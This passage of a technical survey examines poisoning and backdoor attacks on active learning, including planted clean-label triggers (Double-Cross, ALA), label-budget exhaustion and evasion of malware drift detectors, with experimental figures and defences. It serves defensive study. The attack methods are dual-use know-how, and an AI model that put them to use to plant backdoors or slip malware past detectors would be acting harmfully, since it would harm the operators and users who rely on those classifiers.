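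Neural networks may recover less predictably, since ordinary data may do little to correct a planted behaviour. Further clean training did weaken the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. In the attack by Pang and colleagues, however, clean data caused the collapse. They measured accuracy immediately afterwards, so their results don't show how quickly more training would have restored it.

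Recovery also depends on the model learning from clean, correctly labelled examples, which it can't do if it rejects legitimate data, as the moving-centre detector eventually did. And an attacker who needs only one exploit to get through may succeed before the model recovers.

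## Why can choosing which examples to label favour an attacker?

Active learning can make planted examples more likely than clean ones to enter the training set, because an attacker can design them to score well on the acquisition function. In most of the attacks described so far, planted examples had no such advantage.

### How selection multiplies the attacker's share

An active learner labels few examples, so each label has more influence. One false label makes up over 3% of a training set of 30, but only 0.01% of a training set of 10,000. The acquisition function is also predictable. An attacker who estimates the decision boundary, by querying the model or training a substitute, knows roughly which examples uncertainty sampling will pick. If the attacker can also add to the pool, they can make examples that rank highly. Zhi and colleagues, for instance, alter images in ways that people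 do not notice but that raise the model's uncertainty.

The size of the effect follows from three quantities:

poisoning rate in the labelled set = poisoning rate in the pool × selection rate / share of the pool labelled

In the earlier example with 50,000 emails, this gives a poisoning rate of 1% × 40% / 2% = 20%. With random selection, the selection rate would on average equal the share of the pool labelled, so the poisoning rate would stay at 1%.

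Selection therefore multiplied the attacker's share by 20. The multiplier could have reached 50 if the learner had picked every planted email. An attacker who planted 1,000 such emails, 2% of the pool, could have used up all 1,000 labels. Labelling a smaller share of the pool raises the largest possible multiplier, so the saving in labels that makes active learning attractive also increases its exposure to poisoned data.

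### One false answer in a search

The earlier search for a spam cut-off shows how much one wrong label can matter. Suppose the emails' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true cut-off is 0.3. Binary search starts with the label of an email that scores 0.5. This email is spam, but the labeller marks it as legitimate, so the search rules out every cut-off below 0.5.

All the later answers are true. The emails at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 are spam, and each answer lowers the top of the remaining interval. After ten labels, the search has narrowed the cut-off to between 0.5 and 0.501. The filter will accept all the spam that scores between 0.3 and 0.5, which is 20% of all emails. More true answers only bring the estimate closer to 0.5, because the search no longer selects emails that score below 0.5.

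A false answer at any other step also makes the search converge on the score of the email in question:

| False answer | Score of that email | Final cut-off | Emails misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Third | 0.375 | 0.375 | 7.5% |
| Fourth | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 1.25% |

The worst possible error halves with each step, so an attacker who can falsify only one answer should usually falsify an early one.

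Now suppose the learner labels 1,000 random emails and chooses the cut-off that contradicts the fewest labels. One false label at 0.5 has little effect, because about 200 of the labelled emails lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and nearly all their labels would contradict a cut-off of 0.5. An attacker would have to falsify more than half of those labels to move the estimate that far. A single false label could matter only right beside the true cut-off, where it might move the estimate by a few thousandths.

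### Repairing the search

The learner can guard against false answers by repeating its questions. If at most one answer in the whole search can be false, it can ask each question twice, and a third time if the answers differ. Ten steps then take at most 21 labels instead of ten. If up to k answers can be false, each step needs k + 1 matching answers, so ten steps take at most 10(k + 1) + k labels, or 120 when k is ten.

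Asking a labeller the same question again only works if the answer can change. A bribed labeller can give the same false answer every time, which is one reason to ask several people and take the majority answer.

The learner can also keep each cut-off until two answers contradict it. The false answer at 0.5 then doesn't rule out the cut-offs below 0.5, and the learner has to request more labels there. If emails at 0.49 and 0.48 are labelled spam, at least two answers contradict every cut-off above 0.5, and the search can continue in the right region. This method uses other emails to check the false answer, so it does not depend on asking about the same email again, but the learner has to keep requesting labels in places that ordinary binary search would have abandoned.

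### How much corruption can any learner tolerate?

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a worst case in which an attacker replaces each training example with probability β. The attacker can choose the replacement and its label, has unlimited computing power, and knows the correct rule, the data distribution and the learner's internal state. The learner must, with high probability, reach an error rate below ε for any data distribution and any correct rule in a given class.

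This is the source of the limit ε / (1 + ε) that Barreno and colleagues cited. A simple case shows where it comes from. Suppose a share ε of all emails are invoices from unknown senders, and the learner already knows how to classify everything else. Honest invoices make up (1 − β)ε of the training data, all correctly labelled. The attacker turns every corrupted example into an invoice with the opposite label. Both labels are equally common when:

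β = (1 − β)ε, or β = ε / (1 + ε)

At that point the data look the same whether such invoices are spam or not, so the learner can only guess, however much data it has. Below the limit, learning may be possible, but *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that learning needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the distance below the limit and d measures the complexity of the class of rules. Close to the limit, halving the distance can quadruple the data needed.

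Random mistakes are much less harmful than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many learning methods can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when each label is wrong independently with the same probability, below one half. Experiments with random labelling errors may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a labeller who lies.

The limit assumes that the learner receives random examples, so it does not directly apply to a set chosen by an acquisition function. An active learner that is uncertain about invoices will request labels for honest invoices as well as planted ones. If it picks both at the same rate, the attacker gains no advantage among the invoices, but the attacker can gain one by making planted invoices score higher than honest ones.

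### What theory says about active learning

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) analysed active learning in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. In their setting, the learner requests labels from a pool of m examples, and an attacker can alter a share η of the pool, choosing which examples to change and what labels they carry. They assumed that some rule in the learner's class fits all the unaltered data perfectly, and that the attacker in effect knows which labels the learner will request. The attacker can then ensure that the first ηm requests are all for altered examples. With a pool of 100,000 and η = 1%, the learner's first 1,000 labels could all come from altered examples.

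Their solution generalises the idea of keeping discarded cut-offs:

1. Start with every rule in the class.
2. Go through the pool in order and request a label only if the remaining rules disagree about the example.
3. Discard a rule once it contradicts more than ηm of the labels received.
4. At the end, classify an input only if all the remaining rules agree about it, and otherwise abstain.

The right rule contradicts at most ηm labels, so it always survives. When all the surviving rules agree on an input, their answer is therefore correct, even if the attacker aimed the whole attack at that input. The attacker can still make the learner abstain.

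The number of labels needed is, up to logarithmic factors, on the order of:

θ(ηm + d)

Here d is again the complexity of the class, and θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how widely nearly correct rules disagree. Cut-offs that misclassify at most a share r of emails can lie on either side of the true one, so together they can disagree with it about a share 2r of emails, and θ is 2. For the pool of 100,000 with 1% altered, the formula gives about 2,000 labels before the omitted factors are included, while binary search needs 17 if every answer is true. The method would also abstain on the emails closest to the cut-off, up to about 4% of the total. If only 0.01% of the pool is altered, the formula gives about 22 labels, so the method can still save many labels when attackers control very little of the pool.

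Balcan and colleagues also considered an attacker who alters the pool but cannot foresee the learner's random choices. A learner that draws examples at random before deciding which to label can then give a similar guarantee, though it abstains on a somewhat larger region. The number of labels it needs does not depend on the size of the pool. A very large pool helps the stronger attacker, who can foresee the learner's choices, because 1% of a larger pool is more examples to put in front of the labeller. Ordinary uncertainty sampling makes no random choices, so an attacker with a good copy of the model may be nearly as powerful as the stronger attacker.

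These guarantees hold only if the operator sets η in advance and the attacker does not exceed it. They also assume that the correct rule does not change, so they do not cover concept drift.

### Four ways to attack the selection process

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014), in *Adversarial Active Learning*, argue that security has a particular need for active learning, because attackers constantly change their methods and defenders need new labels to keep up. They distinguish weaknesses that come from active learning's own assumptions from weaknesses of all machine learning that active learning makes worse. An attacker can exploit the process in at least four ways:

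| Attack | What the attacker needs | Labels | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the labeller | Control over some answers | False | Moves the boundary, possibly for good |
| Plant examples near the boundary | Access to the pool and an estimate of the boundary | Correct | Distorts the boundary or installs a backdoor |
| Exhaust the labelling budget | Access to the pool | Correct, or no clear answer | Delays learning |
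| Steer selection away from a region | Access to the pool, or control over the attacker's own inputs | Correct, if requested at all | Leaves the model's mistakes in that region uncorrected |

#### Corrupting the labeller

The false answer in the binary search is an attack of this kind. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) notes that researchers usually assume the labeller is accurate, although paid online workers may give wrong answers out of carelessness or to change the result. The attacker does not need to choose the examples, because the acquisition function already sends the most influential ones to the labeller.

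#### Planting examples near the boundary

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues tested an attack on a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, so the examples nearest the boundary determine its position. In each round, the attacker added the example near the current boundary that would reduce accuracy most if the learner requested its label, and the classifier got worse. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), led by a different Miller, describe and criticise the experiment in *Adversarial Learning*.

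In the experiment, the attacker knew the exact classifier after every round and the true distribution of the data. Miller, Hu and colleagues call knowledge of the distribution "wholly unrealistic". They point out that finding the boundary by probing would take many queries between rounds, especially with thousands of features instead of two. They also conclude from the description that the labeller sometimes mislabelled the attacker's examples, and that the attack depended on this.

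Their own experiments tested whether correctly labelled examples could do harm. They drew points from two overlapping clusters and gave the learner ten labelled points, five from each cluster, and a pool of 190 unlabelled ones. In each round, the attacker added a point exactly on the current boundary, choosing the one expected to help the learner least. The labeller always labelled points using the best possible boundary.

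Uncertainty sampling picked the attacker's point every time. In one trial, the boundary was visibly tilted after nine labels. A straight boundary can tilt like this because correcting one end also moves the other. Averaged over ten trials, the attack increased the error rate for about the first 15 labels, after which the learner recovered. Once the boundary was nearly right, the planted points may even have helped to refine it.

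In the binary search, an email planted in the middle of the remaining interval is the one the learner would have requested anyway, and a correct label for it can only help. To do lasting harm with correct labels, an attacker needs something more, such as a backdoor trigger or a model too simple to fit both the planted examples and the legitimate ones.

The attack delayed learning much more when the classifier had to tell handwritten 5s from 6s, with 784 pixels as features. Of the methods tested, uncertainty sampling was the most accurate without the attack and the least accurate with it. Random selection did well under attack but poorly without it. Mixing uncertainty sampling with another criterion reduced the damage.

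This second experiment has a limitation that favours the attacker. The planted images were projections onto the boundary, and some looked like a 5 and a 6 on top of each other. The labeller was another support vector machine, trained on all the data, and it had to choose one of the two digits. A person could have refused to label such an image.

#### Exhausting the budget

An attacker can also waste labels without trying to change the boundary. If analysts can label 200 files a month, and the attacker submits 200 harmless files that the detector classifies with high uncertainty, there may be no labels left for anything else. Even if every label is correct, the detector falls behind on new malware. This delay can be as useful to the attacker as lasting damage, because the malware only needs to get through before the detector catches up.

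#### Steering selection away

Uncertainty sampling already misses mistakes that the model makes confidently, and an attacker can exploit this. A malware author can adjust a program until the detector is confident that it is harmless, so no analyst will see it. The attacker can also plant harmless files beforehand that share unusual features with the malware, so that the model becomes confident that those features are harmless. A false label can have the same effect, as when the answer at 0.5 stopped the search from going any lower.

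In *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012) tested an "adding attack" and a "deleting attack" on the step where a learner using naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, selects examples to label. Both attacks made the selection less efficient.

### Does selection also expose the attacker?

Active learning sends unusual examples to people, which may help defenders. *ALADIN*, a system for detecting network intrusions, looks for both uncertain examples and rare classes so that security experts see what its developers call "interesting traffic". An expert may therefore see a planted example that would have gone unnoticed in a large, automatically labelled dataset. Miller, Hu and colleagues argue that labellers can block an attack by rejecting examples they cannot confidently classify.

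A small labelled set also takes less time to check. At one minute per email, a second person could review 1,000 labelled emails in about 17 hours. Reviewing the whole pool of 50,000 would take about 833 hours.

This is a good argument for choosing active learning over training on thousands of unreviewed user reports, but a weaker one for choosing it over random selection. A random sample of 1,000 emails gets the same attention from labellers, but in the earlier example it would contain about ten planted emails instead of 200. Labellers would have to reject 95% of the 200 to leave only ten.

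Selection does give labellers more chances to notice an attack. If they have an independent 2% chance of recognising each planted email, they have an 18% chance of spotting at least one among ten and a 98% chance among 200. This helps if the operator responds to one suspicious email by looking for others from the same source. But if the planted emails all look equally innocent, 200 may be no easier to detect than ten.

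Labellers may also fail to notice an attack because nobody has asked them to look for one. Miller, Hu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study of altered digit images, in which participants classified the images but were not asked whether anyone had tampered with them. *End-to-End Active Learning for Computer Security Experts* (2018) criticises many researchers for treating annotators as mere sources of correct labels and overlooking how they use the system. A labelling tool that offers only "spam" and "not spam" gives people no way to report a suspicious message.

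Human review is most likely to outweigh the attacker's advantage when the planted examples look odd or work only with false labels, and when independent experts can reject them and trace their source. The attacker's advantage is likely to be greater when anyone can add to the pool, the labelling budget is small, and the planted examples look ordinary and have correct labels. Human review does not protect against a corrupt labeller working alone or catch examples that the acquisition function never selects.

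## What have experiments on poisoned active learning found?

Experiments have confirmed that an outsider can install a backdoor by planting images that are then selected, correctly labelled and learned. How well such an attack works depends largely on what the attacker can find out about the model. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations with image classifiers, and only one of the experiments below used real labellers.

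### A backdoor planted from outside

In 2021, researchers presented Double-Cross, an attack on classifiers that keep learning through active learning. Their example is a website that uses a classifier to block racist advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements that all contain the same faint pattern. The classifier is uncertain about them, so the site passes them to its labellers, who see nothing wrong and mark them as acceptable. After retraining, the classifier treats the pattern as a sign of an acceptable advertisement, so the attacker can add it to racist ones to get them accepted.

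The pattern has to make the classifier uncertain without catching the labellers' attention. It must also be the same in every planted image, so that the classifier learns to connect it with the label. When the attacker later uses the backdoor, the pattern can be stronger than in the planted images, because no labeller will see it.

The attacker in these experiments doesn't know the classifier's architecture or parameters, but can send it images and see its outputs. In the grey-box version, the outputs include probabilities and the attacker knows the acquisition function. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the predicted class and doesn't know the acquisition function, so it uses a wrong prediction as a rough sign that the classifier is uncertain.

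The main target was a standard neural network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network selected a new image for labeling if its probabilities for the two most likely classes differed by less than 0.3. After the attack, it classified more than 90% of images with the pattern as the attacker's chosen class, and it was as accurate as before on ordinary images. The planted images amounted to less than 0.1% of the real training images.

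In one grey-box test, the attacker wanted the network to classify images with the pattern as Rottweilers, and 778 planted images passed selection and labelling. They made up only about 0.06% of all the training images. But an average ImageNet class has about 1,280 images, so they would have made up more than a third of the images labelled as Rottweilers.

The black-box attack succeeded less often on two collections of smaller images. Over 50 rounds of retraining, its average success rate was 68% on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes) and 48% on SVHN (digits from house numbers). The researchers found it harder to make inconspicuous patterns for low-resolution images. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed only about 28 planted images per round, alongside 5,000 real images of the same class.

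Repeating the attack made it stronger. In another test with Rottweilers, the backdoor worked more often after two rounds with 256 planted images each than after one round with 512. The network trained on each planted image only once, so the second batch reinforced what it had learned from the first. Fainter patterns also became effective over more rounds. An attacker can plant fewer or less noticeable images at a time and still build a reliable backdoor, as long as the network keeps retraining.

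### What real labellers did

The researchers also tested whether people would give the planted images the labels the attack needs. In June 2020, they set up their own ImageNet classifier on Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service that can send uncertain images to paid online workers. By default, SageMaker requested a label for any image with a margin below 0.5, a looser threshold than the 0.3 used in the simulations. All the planted images fell below 0.5.

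The workers received 1,000 images from five classes, 210 of them planted and 790 clean. Three workers looked at each image and could answer "unsure" instead of choosing a class. Of the planted images, 98.1% received the label the attacker wanted, while 99.1% of the clean images received the correct label. The remaining planted images, about four, were all labeled "unsure".

This is good evidence that ordinary labelling does not stop the attack, but the task was easy. The five classes were motorhomes, Rottweilers, crayfish, hummingbirds and great grey owls, which few people would confuse even if an image looked slightly odd. Nobody had told the workers to look for tampering, because SageMaker's labelling guidelines did not cover it. An occasional "unsure" would not have revealed the attack, since some clean images were also marked "unsure".

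The researchers tested selection and labelling on a commercial service, reusing planted images that had already installed a backdoor in their simulations. They did not test whether the classifier also learned the backdoor from the workers' labels, so they tested the effect of retraining only in simulation.

### How much does selection add?

Zhi and colleagues compared uncertainty sampling with random selection in their 2025 experiments to measure what the acquisition function contributes. Their attack, called ALA, also plants correctly labelled images that contain a trigger. It starts with images for which the model's predictions are already uncertain and searches for variations that make the predictions more uncertain.

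The experiments simulated a model that has to adapt to unfamiliar data after deployment. The researchers trained the model on clean images, then built a pool from the dataset's test images by adding distortions such as blur or noise until the model misclassified every image. In each of ten rounds, the model could select 1% of the pool for labeling, and it was then retrained. The labels came from the dataset, not from people.

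On CIFAR-10, the attacker planted 50 of the pool's 10,000 images, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, all from the class that the backdoor was meant to produce. The researchers repeated the attack with each of the ten classes as the target and averaged the results. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image.

| Selection method | Selection rate, before the search for uncertain variations | Selection rate, after it | Attack success rate, before | Attack success rate, after |
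|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

An attack with no effect would score about 10% on this measure, probably because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class. For comparison, forcing all 50 planted images into the first round of labels gave a success rate of 46%. Selecting images by entropy or least confidence gave about the same rate without forcing any in.

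Margin sampling picked far fewer of the planted images. The attacker had searched for images with high entropy, and with ten classes an image can have high entropy even when the most likely class is clearly more probable than the second. These results don't show that margin sampling is safer, because an attacker who knew that the model used it could search for small margins instead.

### From 5 planted labels to 45

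We can calculate from these rates how strongly selection concentrated the poison. The numbers below are our calculations, not counts that Zhi and colleagues report.

The model labels 1,000 of the 10,000 images. Random selection should pick a tenth of the 50 planted images, or about 5, which leaves the poisoning rate at 0.5% in the labelled set. Entropy picks 89.4% of them, or about 45:

poisoning rate in the labelled set = 45 / 1,000 = 4.5%

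Selection therefore multiplied the attacker's share by about nine. The largest possible multiplier was ten, because the model labelled a tenth of the pool.

The concentration was even greater at the start. In the first round, when the model requested only 100 labels, entropy had already selected 89.4% of the 50 planted images, which was also its final rate. About 45% of those labels therefore went to planted images. With 100 planted images, least confidence picked 82% of them in the first round, so planted images received about 82 of the first 100 labels. This is close to the worst case that Balcan and colleagues analysed, in which the attacker captures all of the learner's early requests.

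Such a high concentration of planted images could expose the attack. They all belonged to one class, so nearly half of the first 100 labels, or more than four-fifths in the larger attack, would have been the same. An operator who expected ten classes of roughly equal size might notice. A more careful attacker could spread the images over several rounds, but would then have to keep the model uncertain about them as it changed.

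Checking accuracy would not have revealed the planted images, because with entropy selection, accuracy on the clean images in the pool was 55.2% with them and 55.0% without them. The acquisition functions also brought little benefit to offset the added risk. In the same tests, random selection gave 57.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than any of the three uncertainty measures. The uncertainty measures beat random selection by two to three percentage points on a collection of clothing images and by at most 1.4 on SVHN.

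### Why selected images may still fail

The share of planted images selected does not by itself determine whether a backdoor works. The highest success rate that Zhi and colleagues report is 94%, on SVHN with 1% of the pool poisoned. In that test, entropy-based selection picked 86% of the planted images and random selection picked 11%, but the attack still succeeded 84% of the time with random selection. The model apparently learned this trigger from so few examples that the other planted images added little.

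The selection method made a larger difference on SVHN when the attacker poisoned only 0.5% of the pool. The attack's success rate was 93% with entropy selection and 65% with random selection. But the random results ranged from 51% to 74% across different lengths of the attacker's search for uncertain variations. That search should have little effect on a model that selects at random, so much of the range may be chance. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence.

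The attack did much worse with a second type of trigger, a small, barely visible patch. On CIFAR-10, least confidence selection picked 89% of the planted images with the patch, but the backdoor worked only 27% of the time, compared with 11% under random selection. Forcing all the planted images into the first round raised this to 55%, so the model could learn the patch. The changes that made the model less certain about the images may also have made the patch harder to learn. On SVHN, the patch had no effect, even when every planted image entered the first round.

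Success rates also varied by target class. With the wave pattern and 1% of the CIFAR-10 pool poisoned, the average success rate for the uncertainty measures was around 50% or less, but the rate was above 50% for more than half of the target classes and above 70% for some.

The unusual pool makes it hard to predict how ALA would perform elsewhere. The model had misclassified every image in it, whereas a real pool would contain many easy images. The planted images might then stand out more, or the operator might have less reason to use active learning. No other group appears to have published a replication.

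### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in ALA has a copy of the current model, including its parameters, and can alter new data before it enters the pool. An outsider would rarely have this much access and would usually have to design the poison using a substitute model.

ALA did not transfer between models. When Zhi and colleagues designed planted images for one model and tested them on another, both the selection rate and the attack success rate fell to about the level of random selection. This happened both when the models had different architectures and when they differed only in their random starting weights. Three standard methods for improving transfer did not help. Two models can be equally accurate and still be uncertain about different images, so an image that ranks high for labelling under one model may rank low under the other.

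This limits what the attacker gains from selection, but the attack can still do harm. When random selection is enough for the model to learn the trigger, as on SVHN, the attack may work even if the acquisition function doesn't favor poisoned examples.

#### Asking the real model

Double-Cross avoids the transfer problem by querying the classifier it is attacking. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model, but may need to make many queries. For ImageNet, the researchers allowed up to about 520,000 queries to develop a pattern, which would take six days at one query per second. They could stop earlier and still install a backdoor, but the pattern tended to be easier to see, and finding an inconspicuous one with fewer queries depended heavily on the starting conditions.

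So many queries might attract attention. In 2017, Miller, Hu and colleagues argued that a service could detect attacks that copy a model by sending it random inputs, even if the attacker spread them over many machines, because such inputs look nothing like legitimate ones. The queries in Double-Cross are harder to recognise because they are real photographs with a pattern added. A limit on queries per account could still slow the attacker down, and a classifier that gives no answers to outsiders would prevent this method.

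#### Attacking a shared component

An attacker may not need to query the classifier if the developers built it on a public network. Many developers with little data take a large pre-trained network, keep its parameters fixed, and use it to turn each input into a list of features, then train only a small classifier on those features. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, studied an attacker who knows which public network the developers use but has no access to the small classifier and doesn't know the acquisition function.

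The attack makes the public network produce almost identical features for very different inputs, such as a bird, a horse and a dog. People label these images correctly, but the small classifier can't learn to tell them apart from their features, so it stays uncertain and keeps requesting labels for more of them. This uses up the labelling budget and lowers the classifier's overall accuracy, but does not install a backdoor.

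In the experiments, the classifier started with 20 clean labelled examples and requested 500 more labels, using entropy. The attacker had planted 500 examples in the pool. The researchers tested small classifiers with one or two layers on two collections of photographs and one of spoken commands:

| Data | Layers | Selection rate | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
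| STL-10 photographs | One | 100% | 86% | 35% |
| STL-10 photographs | Two | 86% | 84% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | One | 100% | 43% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Two | 83% | 43% | 34% |
| Spoken commands | One | 100% | 25% | 14% |
| Spoken commands | Two | 99.8% | 26% | 14% |

Random selection would have picked about 13% of the planted examples on STL-10 and less than 2% on the other two datasets.

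Part of the damage comes from the loss of clean labels. With a selection rate of 100%, the attacked classifier used all 500 requests on planted examples and had only its 20 initial clean ones to learn from, while the classifier without an attack had 520. The experiment does not separate this loss from any further harm done by the planted examples. The distinction may not matter much to the operator, because the labelling budget is used up either way.

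Müller and Böttinger's attack worked on classifiers the attacker had never seen because it did not depend on their decision boundaries. Any small classifier built on the same public network receives the same confusing features. ALA depends on the exact points where one particular model is uncertain, and these change even if the model is retrained from a new random start. Keeping the final classifier secret may therefore protect it against ALA but do little against Müller and Böttinger's attack if the network it is built on is public.

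The attack stopped working when the developers also trained the public network on the new data, because this changed the network's features. But that training takes many labelled examples, which a new active learner does not yet have, so the attacker can fill the early rounds with poisoned data before the developers can respond.

### When uncertainty sampling avoids the poison

Uncertainty sampling can also leave planted images out. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, used it to choose a clean subset from a training set that contained a backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 5% of the training images had a trigger and a false label. The researchers trained a network on the whole set, then trained a new network on only the images with the least certain predictions.

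The share of poisoned images in the selected subset was usually below 5%. A trigger is an easy shortcut to the label, so the network quickly became confident about images that contained one, and they ranked low on uncertainty. This result was unstable because selection based on uncertainty at a single point in training often included many poisoned images, especially towards the end, when the network had become confident about clean images too. Adding up each image's entropy over many passes through the data brought the poisoned share close to zero.

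The apparent contradiction with ALA may come from what each model had learned before it ranked the images. Zhao and Wressnegger's network had already trained on the poisoned images and their labels. ALA's model ranked the planted images before training on any of their labels, and the attacker had designed those images to make the model uncertain. After ALA's first round, the uncertainty measures picked few of the remaining planted images. Zhi and colleagues attribute this to retraining, which changed the decision boundary and may have made the model less uncertain about those images.

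If an attacker keeps planting the same trigger, the model could therefore gradually stop requesting labels for examples that contain it. That would limit further poisoning, but only because the model had already learned the trigger.

### Other ways of choosing examples

Zhi and colleagues did not test acquisition functions that select for variety, but they expect that these may also be vulnerable. An attacker could not get planted examples selected just by making the model uncertain, and would need to plan around the distances between examples or the way they form clusters. Zhao and Wressnegger found that a method designed to cover the whole dataset was more likely to include poisoned images, because it also selects unusual images.

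Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, tested a method that sorts the pool into clusters and picks the images least like those already labelled. It also trains on altered copies of the labelled images. The task was to distinguish aeroplanes from frogs, with up to 3,000 training images. Under a poisoning attack, the method was about as accurate as random selection with half as many labels.

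That result gives little evidence about whether the method resists poisoning. The attack was meant to change the classification of individual images while leaving overall accuracy intact, so overall accuracy should be similar even if the attack succeeded. Lin and colleagues also argue that uncertainty sampling is more exposed to poisoning than random selection, but they did not test this claim, because they compared only their new method with random selection. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026), which proposes acquisition functions that combine the two criteria, also warns that active learning may be vulnerable to poisoning, although its main aim is to improve accuracy.

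## What do malware detectors and recorded incidents show?

Malware detection combines most of the conditions described so far. The data drifts quickly, active learning is the predominant response according to Saul and colleagues, and much of the new data comes from the people the detector is supposed to stop. Experiments on malware detectors show what such an attacker could achieve, while records of real incidents are much less precise but show what people have tried.

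### How a drift detector decides that a file is new

A drift detector's score can also serve as an acquisition function, which chooses the files to label. Analysts label the files it ranks as least like the training data, and the operator retrains on them. An analyst can still catch malware that fools the classifier if the drift detector selects it for labeling. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) therefore attacked the classifier and the drift detector together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They used two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent, which measure novelty differently.

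CADE uses an autoencoder, which compresses each file into a point in space. The training pulls files of the same class together and pushes the classes apart, but each point must also keep enough detail to reconstruct the file's original features. CADE then measures a file's distance d from the centre of a class and compares it with m, the median distance for that class's training files. Yang and colleagues give the score as:

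anomaly score = |d − m| / (b × m)

where b is a constant. CADE calculates this for harmless software and for malware and keeps the lower result, so a file counts as new only if it fits neither class.

Transcendent uses the distance from a decision boundary instead. Suppose the classifier calls a file harmless. Transcendent finds the share of harmless training files that fit their class no better than this file does, say 60%, and the share of malware training files that fit the malware class no better than it does, say 10%. The score is:

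0.60 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.54

Transcendent gives a file a higher score for a class the further the file lies on that class's side of the boundary, and a low score marks the file as new. It can therefore fail to flag a strange file that lies deep on the harmless side. CADE would flag that file because it is far from the centres of both classes.

### Poisoning the classifier and the drift detector

Yang and colleagues simulated an operator who trained a malware detector on Windows files from September 2019 or earlier, or on Android apps from 2019. Analysts could inspect 500 files from a later month, which was 8% of that month's Windows files or 12% of its Android apps. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used it to build substitute models.

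The attack was a clean-label backdoor whose trigger was a fixed set of changes to a file's features. The attacker made these changes first to harmless files and later to malware. The attacker could only add to a file, because removing content might break the program, and could change just 17 of the 2,381 features of a Windows file.

With the strongest trigger, 100 poisoned Windows files, less than 0.5% of the training set, were enough for the retrained classifier to accept all the malware that carried it. But the unpoisoned classifier accepted all of it too. Yang and colleagues had designed each trigger to push malware across the existing decision boundary, so it also worked as plain evasion. Comparing their results with and without poisoning shows how much the poison added. These figures are for triggers designed on a substitute classifier, with 1,000 poisoned Windows files or 4,000 poisoned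 Android apps:

| Trigger | Malware accepted without poisoning | Malware accepted after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, weakest | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, strongest | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning helped the attacker mainly when the trigger was weak. When the attacker designed the strongest Windows trigger on a small autoencoder, the attack succeeded 95.6% of the time without poisoning and 91.3% of the time with it.

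Malware that also had to avoid the drift detector needed to stay out of the 500 most unfamiliar files. If the detector used an autoencoder, adding more poisoned files could make this harder. The autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files far enough apart to reconstruct each one, and there is little room near the centre of the harmless class. As poisoned files accumulate, the autoencoder can move every file with the trigger away from that centre.

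Yang and colleagues give the combined success rates only in a plot, but they list the distances. In a small autoencoder trained on Windows files, malware with a trigger designed on a model of the same structure lay 1.15 units from the harmless centre after 100 poisoned files and 2.33 units after 1,000. In a larger autoencoder, the distance hardly changed (0.63 and 0.59). On the Android apps, which have far more features, the distance grew even in the larger autoencoder, from 1.72 units with 500 poisoned apps to 2.39 with 4,000. An attacker who tested the poison only on a copy of the classifier would not notice the distance growing and might plant too much poison.

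The experiment leaves out one difficulty for the attacker, which is that poisoned files must look unfamiliar enough for the drift detector to select them, while malware with the same trigger must later look familiar. Retraining in between may make the trigger familiar. But Yang and colleagues assumed that every file added at retraining was poisoned, so they did not test whether the detector would select poisoned files for analysts to review ahead of genuine new ones.

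### Thirty months of retraining under attack

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested Android malware detectors over a much longer period. They used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malware. Each detector trained on the apps from 2021 and then received 400 new labels a month, in most cases for the apps it was least confident about. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

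The attacker took pieces of code from harmless apps and grafted up to 100 of them into each malicious app, leaving its harmful functions intact. The strongest attacker could see the whole model and always added the piece that lowered the malware score most. Herzog and colleagues compared three settings:

- No attacker. The detector classifies and learns from unmodified apps.
- Attack without feedback. Each month the attacker modifies the malware that the detector has caught, but the detector retrains only on the originals.
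- Attack with feedback. Modified malware replaces the originals, so analysts may label it and the detector may learn from it.

The last setting had two versions. In one, the attacker stopped modifying an app as soon as the detector classified it as benign. In the other, the attacker continued until the detector was also confident enough that it would probably not request a label for the app.

The evasion rate in the table is the share of malware that the detector would have caught without modification but accepted with it. The results with feedback are for the attacker who stopped early.

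| Detector | F1, no attacker | Evasion rate, no feedback | Evasion rate, with feedback | F1, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, a linear model | 0.305 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random forest, a set of decision trees | 0.383 | 100% | 79.6% | 0.075 |
| HCC, the method of Chen and colleagues | 0.381 | 100% | 82.9% | 0.072 |
| DeepDrebin, a simple neural network | 0.375 | 100% | 55.4% | 0.174 |
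| DRMD, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.436 | 100% | 26.0% | 0.323 |
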